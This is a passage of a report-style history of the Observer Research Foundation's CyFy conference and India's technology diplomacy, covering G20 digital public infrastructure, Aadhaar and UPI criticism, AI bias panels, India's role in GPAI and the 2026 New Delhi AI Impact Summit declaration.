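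Governance Now's *Report of India's G20 Task Force on Digital Public Infrastructure released* (2024) also credits a government task force led by Amitabh Kant, India's chief G20 negotiator, and Nandan Nilekani, the founding chairman of the Aadhaar authority. The government set up the task force in January 2023, according to Lokmat Times' *Under its G20 presidency, India suggested ways to elevate digital public goods* (2024).

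Chaudhuri does not mention ORF or CyFy, but the omission is not very significant because Chaudhuri ran Carnegie India, which organises a competing conference. The ministers thanked five international organisations but no think tanks.

ORF did have an official way to make its case through the Think20 (T20), the G20's track for think tanks, whose secretariat it ran. T20 India's *T20 Secretariat Structure* lists Samir Saran, CyFy's founder, as chair, and Ray as one of two coordinators of the task force on DPI. Saran told ThePrint that the T20 had produced 323 policy briefs. In its annual report on 2022, ORF described itself as dedicated to "influencing policies" while also serving as the secretariat.

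The best test of that influence is a T20 request that was not already government policy. T20 India's *Think20 India Communiqué* (2023), dated 31 July, called for a G20 working group on DPI to work on minimum principles, privacy guidelines and international standards. The leaders' declaration creates no such group in its text on DPI, though it does create one on the empowerment of women. The communiqué also came more than a month after most delegations had begun to agree. *Defining the Digital Public Infrastructure Approach* (Kapoor and Watson, 2023), a T20 brief on the definition itself, is dated August, the month in which the ministers adopted their own definition.

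CyFy most likely publicized a policy the government already held, though its speakers may have influenced the details. UNDP's head in India was on the "Digital G20" panel, and UNDP's *G20 Digital Ministers Recognize Digital Public Infrastructure as an Accelerator* (2023) describes the agency as India's "knowledge partner" on the subject. But no available document links any wording in the G20 texts to a CyFy session.

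### Start-ups, women and gig workers

CyFy's discussions of inclusion went beyond DPI. In 2019 the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) held a panel called "Innovating for the Next Billion", after the technology industry's phrase for people in developing countries who are about to come online. The panel's question was whether start-ups in Asia and Africa, with products designed for local needs, could beat the big technology companies when rich countries still had most of the purchasing power. A co-founder of iSPIRT chaired it. By 2022 ORF was using the phrase "the Next Million" and asking whether investors should look beyond the large start-up hubs to places where profit mattered less than helping "the most excluded". That would be a lot to expect of investors, and the programme does not specify who would bear the losses.

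A lunch session in 2022 was about how women "reclaim" online spaces and exercise consent there. The speakers included a member of parliament, a Supreme Court advocate and several company founders, and the moderator worked for the dating app Bumble. The session focused on women who were already online. G20 leaders addressed access the following year, when they promised to halve the digital gender gap by 2030.

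The 2022 panel on gig workers, "We Bargain", had the most concrete questions. Drivers and couriers who work through apps are usually independent contractors, so they lack the protection labour law gives employees. One remedy is to reclassify them as employees. Another is to separate social protection from the workplace, so that people keep it whoever they work for. Uber's head of policy for South India and Sri Lanka was on the panel, but the programme lists nobody from a union or a drivers' association.

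Gig work is easier to trace into the T20 than DPI is. Sunaina Kumar, an ORF fellow on the gig work panel, became executive director of the T20 secretariat, and the communiqué asked the G20 to work on social protection and adequate pay for gig workers. But gig work was a common topic by then, and many other researchers contributed to the communiqué.

### Criticism and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism of DPI came from inside the T20. In *Unpacking Digital Public Infrastructure*, a July 2023 T20 India brief, Aarushi Gupta and Aman Nair complained that nobody had defined the term properly. Some definitions describe what DPI ought to be, such as inclusive and accountable. Others list examples, usually ones that people already regard as successes. Under either kind of definition, DPI can hardly fail, because a system that shuts people out can be dismissed as not proper DPI.

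Chaudhuri defends the loose wording by arguing that it allowed twenty governments to agree, and that a framework can be useful without being enforceable. This explains the wording well enough, but Gupta and Nair also wanted governments to test whether DPI suits a particular service before building it, and the G20 framework contains no such test.

The evidence on exclusion is stronger than the argument over definitions. Gupta and Nair report that fingerprint checks on their own have not significantly reduced the theft and diversion of welfare goods, but have raised costs for recipients and wrongly excluded some of them. In the best-known study, the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomised which areas of Jharkhand state introduced the checks earlier, in a trial covering about 15 million recipients of subsidised food. The checks did not reduce diversion on average, and benefits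 fell by about 10 per cent among people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number.

Defenders of Aadhaar can point out that diversion fell sharply when Jharkhand later began using records of verified sales to decide how much grain to send to each shop. But legitimate recipients also received significantly less food. Indian rules allow other proof of identity when a fingerprint fails, but this helps only if the shopkeeper follows the rules.

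The main worry about UPI is accountability. NPCI, a company owned by banks, writes the rules and runs the system. The central bank supervises it, but voters have no direct say. In 2020 NPCI announced a 30 per cent cap on any one app's share of UPI payments, but it has since postponed the cap more than once. In 2025 two apps, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, still handled about four-fifths of payments. This is awkward for Kapoor and Ray, who recommend UPI as a route to independence from big technology companies. However, UPI customers can change apps without changing banks, which they could not do if Google owned the whole payment network.

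Indian companies have gained too. Jio, owned by ORF's largest donor, used Aadhaar checks to sign up mobile customers quickly after its launch in 2016. Gupta and Nair see a contradiction here. Advocates in Europe and the United States mostly present DPI as a way to limit corporate power, while those in India also want it to help domestic companies enter the market. Gupta and Nair warn that relying on private companies can weaken accountability.

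*Stacking Up for Resilience* (2025), a book chapter that favours India's approach, answers that private owners of essential services decide who gets them and on what terms, while governments can inspect open code before they use it. That is a good argument for open software, but a weaker answer to the problem of one company dominating the market for apps built on top of it.

### Adoption abroad

India has signed many more agreements on digital public infrastructure (DPI) than it has systems running abroad. *Digital Public Goods and India's Diplomatic Outreach in the Indo-Pacific* (Sinha and Ratna, 2023) describes the government's offer of its systems to neighbouring countries as a form of diplomacy. In June 2023 India signed memoranda on sharing them with Armenia, Sierra Leone, Suriname, and Antigua and Barbuda. Joint statements that year with the United States, the European Union and France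 promised cooperation on DPI in developing countries. These commitments are not evidence that anyone has used a service.

The clearest working examples are in identity. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia run national identity systems with the Modular Open Source Identity Platform, free software developed in Bengaluru. Each country keeps its own database and writes its own rules, and the platform is not a copy of Aadhaar. These systems come closest to the export that CyFy discussed in 2022, but Kapoor and Ray were already citing Morocco and the Philippines that autumn, so those two cases did not result from India's G20 presidency.

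By mid-2025 UPI payments worked in seven countries outside India: Bhutan, France, Mauritius, Nepal, Singapore, Sri Lanka and the United Arab Emirates. In most of them, Indian visitors can use UPI to pay at certain shops. The link with Singapore also lets residents of the two countries send each other money. In 2024 the central banks of Namibia and Peru signed agreements to build domestic payment systems with UPI's technology.

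Many countries have developed their own DPI. A University College London survey counted 57 countries with digital identity systems, 93 with digital payment systems and 103 with data exchange systems in October 2024. The count includes systems that were not based on India's, such as Brazil's Pix payments and Estonia's data exchange. In November 2024, India, Brazil and South Africa called for wider use of DPI, now combined with AI, in a joint declaration published by PMIndia, the Indian prime minister's website.

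## AI governance, the Global Partnership on AI and the 2026 summit

By late 2024, AI had become a main subject of India's technology diplomacy. CyFy had held sessions on AI since at least 2017, mostly about bias, jobs and who writes the rules.

### Encoded bias and responsible AI

In 2019 the Observer Research Foundation held a dinner panel called "Autonomous Societies: Encoding Bias", about the worry that governments and companies would hand decisions about people to "black box" algorithms, whose workings outsiders can't inspect, and that these would copy existing hierarchies. Trisha Ray, who sat on the panel, later explained how this happens in an interview, Forum 2000's *Technology* (2022). Amazon had mostly hired men, so software trained on its hiring records learned to reject CVs that suggested the applicant was a woman, though nobody had intended it to. Another panellist was Abeba Birhane,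 then a doctoral student in Dublin and now a prominent critic of the data that companies use to train AI.

In that year's conference journal, edited by Saran and Sukumar, Terri Chapman argued that algorithmic decisions should be easier to explain. Astha Kapoor and Sarayu Natarajan argued in the same journal that India was becoming a "hot bed for micro-tasks" such as labelling data, and that this could hide the workers behind AI systems from view and further exclude people who were already marginalised. Their argument was more specific to the Global South, because a country can supply the labour for AI without having any say in how companies build or use it.

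The fullest account of what speakers said about AI at CyFy is from 21 October 2021. The session's question, according to Observer Research Foundation's *Responsible AI* (2021), was whether algorithms can "bring positive outcomes". According to MediaNama (2021), Nikhil Pahwa's news site, much of the talk was about "dark patterns", designs that trick people into giving consent.

Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, said that research often spreads faster than products, which makes it hard for regulators to keep up. Srikumar suggested that researchers state in their proposals and papers how others might misuse the work and what guardrails it needs. Deepika Raman, who worked on a data and AI project for India's IT ministry, said the government didn't want regulation to hold back innovation and was exploring "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a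 regulator's supervision. Venkatesh Krishnamoorthy of BSA, a software industry group, wanted companies to set up their own processes for finding dark patterns. Everyone favoured diverse teams, but Raman asked whether that meant diversity of gender, class and caste, or of academic training.

According to MediaNama, the researcher proposed self-disclosure, the speaker from the ministry's project proposed sandboxes, and the industry representative proposed internal processes. None of them called for a binding law on AI.

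A year later, CyFy's organisers were more suspicious of voluntary measures. The Observer Research Foundation titled its 2022 panel "Regulatory Subterfuge: Grand Narratives on AI Ethics". It counted more than 160 published sets of ethical principles and asked whether grand declarations were "just theatre to evade governance and accountability for AI harms".

The suspicion is reasonable. A company can publish a fairness principle and appoint an ethics board, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by its software can't sue it for breaking that principle. If ministers accept the principle as good enough, they may never write a law that would let the applicant sue. But principles sometimes lead to law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and the European Union later modelled its AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official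 on the panel, also chaired the Council of Europe committee that negotiated a binding treaty on AI and human rights. No account of the discussion has appeared, so the panel's answer to ORF's question is unknown.

### Catastrophic risk

The 2019 and 2022 programmes contain no session on advanced AI escaping human control or causing a global catastrophe. The closest sessions were about people using AI to do harm. In 2019, a dinner panel discussed warfare, including weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Its speakers included Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on catastrophic risks from technology. In 2022, a panel called "Cyberwar on Auto-pilot" dealt with attackers who use machine learning to make deepfakes, break encryption or get into critical systems.

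In the Forum 2000 interview, recorded in September 2022, Ray, who chaired CyFy that year, said that AI of the *Terminator* kind was "nowhere near possible at present" and that artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most intellectual tasks, was very far off. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month after the conference ended, and the forecast now looks too confident. But it was a common view in 2022, and speakers could already document harms from biased hiring software and opaque welfare systems. CyFy's dates and interests explain its silence on catastrophic risk better than any decision to reject the subject would.

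### India in the Global Partnership on AI

India joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body on responsible AI, at its launch on 15 June 2020. GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) names fourteen countries and the European Union. India and Mexico were the only founders without high-income economies. The members promised to support AI consistent with human rights and "shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD's principles. India doesn't belong to the OECD and had no vote on those principles.

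Only a year earlier, India had refused to join another small group, the Osaka Track. But GPAI ran research projects and made no trade rules, so membership required little of India. In the 2021 edition of *Digital Debates*, Smriti Parsheera asked whether such groups would produce incompatible frameworks for AI. Countries could not agree on global norms, so non-binding coalitions of "like-minded" states were writing their own.

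India then sought to chair GPAI's council. Digital India's government page *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* presents the country's candidacy as that of a large Global South economy and a leader in AI. India served as incoming support chair under Japan in 2023, hosted GPAI's summit in New Delhi that December, and became lead chair for 2024.

India's main request was for access to the resources AI research needs. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), adopted on 13 December, ministers "support the intention of India" to promote fair access to computing power, varied datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. No member promised computing time or money. India did better on agriculture, which became a new priority for GPAI's projects, and ministers said they would seek more members from low and middle-income countries. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state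 for IT, told reporters that the declaration would make the benefits of AI available to all countries, including the Global South, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). The declaration does not use the phrase "Global South".

The ministers also promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". Less than seven months later, again in New Delhi, they merged it with the OECD's work on AI. A July 2024 declaration (GPAI, 2024) brought all OECD members and GPAI countries "on equal footing" into a single partnership under the GPAI name, and combined the two organisations' expert groups. Members decide by consensus whom to admit and what to work on. Serbia took over as chair, and ministers recalled the new arrangement at the next summit, in Belgrade that December (GPAI, 2024).

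The merger was a mixed result for India. It gained an equal say in the OECD's AI work without joining the OECD, and the consensus rule lets it block decisions, a power it also values at the World Trade Organization. But all 38 OECD members were now in the partnership, alongside only six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Senegal was the only African member. Any of the 44 can block a new member, and the partnership is still based on the OECD's principles. India had not turned GPAI into a body where developing countries could set the agenda or get computing power.

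### The AI Impact Summit

India got a much larger stage through a separate series of global AI summits. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea and France followed. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with President Emmanuel Macron in February 2025 and offered to host the next one, which the Indian government called the AI Impact Summit.

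The summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The organisers divided the work into seven themes, or "chakras": skills, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

The governments adopted a declaration on 21 February. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States, China, Russia and Britain among its supporters, although the 88 include the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91. This was a diplomatic success for India, since the United States and Britain had declined to sign the Paris statement a year earlier.

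It also drew in more Global South countries than were ever represented among CyFy's speakers. The list of 89 endorsers that the AI Impact Summit (2026) published with the text includes twelve African countries and ten from Latin America and the Caribbean. Some large developing countries are missing, among them Nigeria, Pakistan, Vietnam and South Africa, and the list includes no reasons for their absence. South Africa's absence is the most surprising, because it had been India's partner in the disputes over digital trade and in the 2024 call to combine DPI with AI.

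Many governments were able to agree partly because they committed to very little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, which is only a few pages long. The table shows the main initiatives and how firmly governments backed them.

| Initiative | Purpose | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources | Took note |
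| Global AI Impact Commons | Copying successful uses of AI in other regions | Took note |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognised its development |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capacity | Took note |
| Reskilling principles and workforce playbook | Preparing workers for AI | Took note |
| Principles on resilient and efficient AI | Lower energy use and cost | Recognised them as a guide |

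Of everything in the declaration, the Charter comes closest to what India had wanted from GPAI, but it creates no fund and allocates no computing power. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, a report for *Fortune*, Nolan (2026) writes that the United States and China account for roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and criticises the declaration for sidestepping this. The governments took note of an Indian proposal to help poorer countries, as the G20 leaders had done with the One Future Alliance in 2023.

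Leading AI companies made two promises, which were also voluntary. The first was to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. The second was to improve the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. This second promise is closely related to the concerns of CyFy's 2019 panel on bias.

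The larger sums were commercial. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology in India over two years. Reliance and its telecoms arm, Jio, pledged $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035. These pledges run well beyond two years, so their total can't be compared directly with Vaishnaw's figure. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030.

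The American delegation offered developing countries another route. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised global oversight and urged countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology. At the same summit, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued that governments and hospitals need control over the off switch of the systems they depend on, because a foreign supplier could withdraw access at any moment. Discussions at CyFy since 2022 had covered what happens when a platform's owners have politics of their own, and Kratsios and Mensch gave opposing answers to that question.

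India moved towards the American approach. On the sidelines of the summit, it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductors and other technology supply chains that aims to counter China. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that in November 2026 India also joined the United States and other partners in an agreement to secure minerals, chip design and energy for AI. India has good reasons to want chips and investment, but its membership of a small supply-chain alliance does nothing for the developing countries outside it.

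### Did development displace safety?

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people at the summit discussed risks "with greater urgency than ever", from child safety to loss of control of AI, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". The words "safety", "risk" and "human rights" do not appear in the declaration. In a short section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security and of voluntary measures by industry.

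At a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024, GPAI's ministers agreed on a long list of dangers from AI, which included malicious use, bias, threats to human rights and children's wellbeing, and security risks from advanced AI. India chaired the meeting, and the United States was a GPAI member. India was therefore willing to endorse a text on risk while also campaigning for access to computing power, which makes it hard to argue that developing countries' interests require silence on safety.

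Either of two other changes by 2026 could explain the weaker text. India now wanted the support of China, Russia and dozens of states outside GPAI, and the United States had a new administration with little interest in global rules. Some policymakers also told Nolan that the shift in priority from governance to commerce had begun in Paris, and that the Delhi summit often felt like a trade fair.

Supporters of the summit's approach give different reasons for it. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomes a shift in focus from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. This argument holds only if the hazards are theoretical, but some existing products already harm children.

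The case for language testing is more convincing. If a company checks its model's safeguards mainly in English, the model may give dangerous medical advice in Bhojpuri or Hausa without anyone at the company noticing. For most of the world's people, testing in their own language is a safety measure, and earlier summits had paid it less attention. Language testing doesn't help with the risk of losing control of AI, which would threaten people whatever language they speak. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about that danger, was pleased that companies had made any commitments and hoped the commitments would lead to binding agreements between governments.

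India gave its own reply at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026), a news agency report, covers a speech by Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister. Singh called for human oversight, respect for human rights and the prevention of misuse, and said that developing countries need more support to take part in writing the rules. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports a promise in the same speech to help make AI "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive". The speech shows that the Indian government doesn't reject safety as a rich country's concern, but it came five months after the summit and created no obligations.

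Commerce seems to have displaced safety at least as much as development did. Developing countries left New Delhi with voluntary frameworks and a promise of better testing in their languages, while companies pledged to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it in India's data centres and other AI infrastructure.

### Links between CyFy and the summits

Several people who spoke at CyFy in 2022 later had roles in these events. Chandrasekhar, who was interviewed at the inauguration, presented GPAI's declaration to the press fourteen months later. Abhishek Singh, then head of the National e-Governance Division, went on to run the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that subsidises computing power for Indian researchers and start-ups. He was also one of the summit's main organisers. One would expect senior officials in the IT ministry to take on such roles, and both men would have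 known that India lacked computing power without attending CyFy.

The UN secretary-general proposed a Global Digital Compact in 2021. Amandeep Singh Gill, then the UN's technology envoy and now head of its office for digital technologies, brought the plan to Delhi in a CyFy 2022 keynote called "A New Digital Compact for the 21st Century", so any influence ran from the UN to CyFy's audience. UN members adopted the compact in September 2024, which led to the Geneva dialogue where India spoke in 2026.

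In January 2026, ORF held pre-summit events for the AI Impact Summit on AI and DPI and on cybersecurity, under its own name rather than CyFy's. In the table, "documented" means records establish the connection, and "plausible" means the timing and subject fit but nothing confirms it.

| Possible link | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ORF contributed to the summit's preparations | Documented | The January 2026 events |
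| CyFy speakers later worked on GPAI or the summit | Documented | Chandrasekhar and Abhishek Singh; this is contact, not influence |
| CyFy's sessions on bias encouraged the promise on language testing | Plausible | Similar concern, seven years earlier, but widely shared elsewhere |
| CyFy shaped India's request to GPAI for computing power | Absent | Not a topic of its AI panels in 2019 or 2022 |
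| CyFy helped India to win the summit | Absent | India made its offer in Paris, over two years after the last known CyFy |
| CyFy's doubts about AI declarations affected Indian policy | Absent | India hosted the adoption of three more by 2026 |

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, according to *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). Schneider and another Swiss official, Benedikt Wechsler, spoke at CyFy 2022, but nothing links their visit to the choice of host. India hopes for practical benefits from working with Switzerland, and Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026) mentions access to computing among the subjects the two countries are exploring.

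ORF has moved its own discussion of AI to other events, including the Raisina Dialogue, which it already used for this while CyFy was running. In 2022 a Raisina panel, *Amoral Machines* (Observer Research Foundation, 2022), asked whether biased automated decisions were rewriting the "social contract", much as CyFy had in 2019. ORF held the Cape Town Conversation in 2025 and returned to AI at the Raisina Dialogue in March 2026, two weeks after the summit closed. Because India's foreign ministry co-hosts Raisina, ORF's main forum for AI is now closer to the government than CyFy, where ORF asked whether official declarations were theatre.
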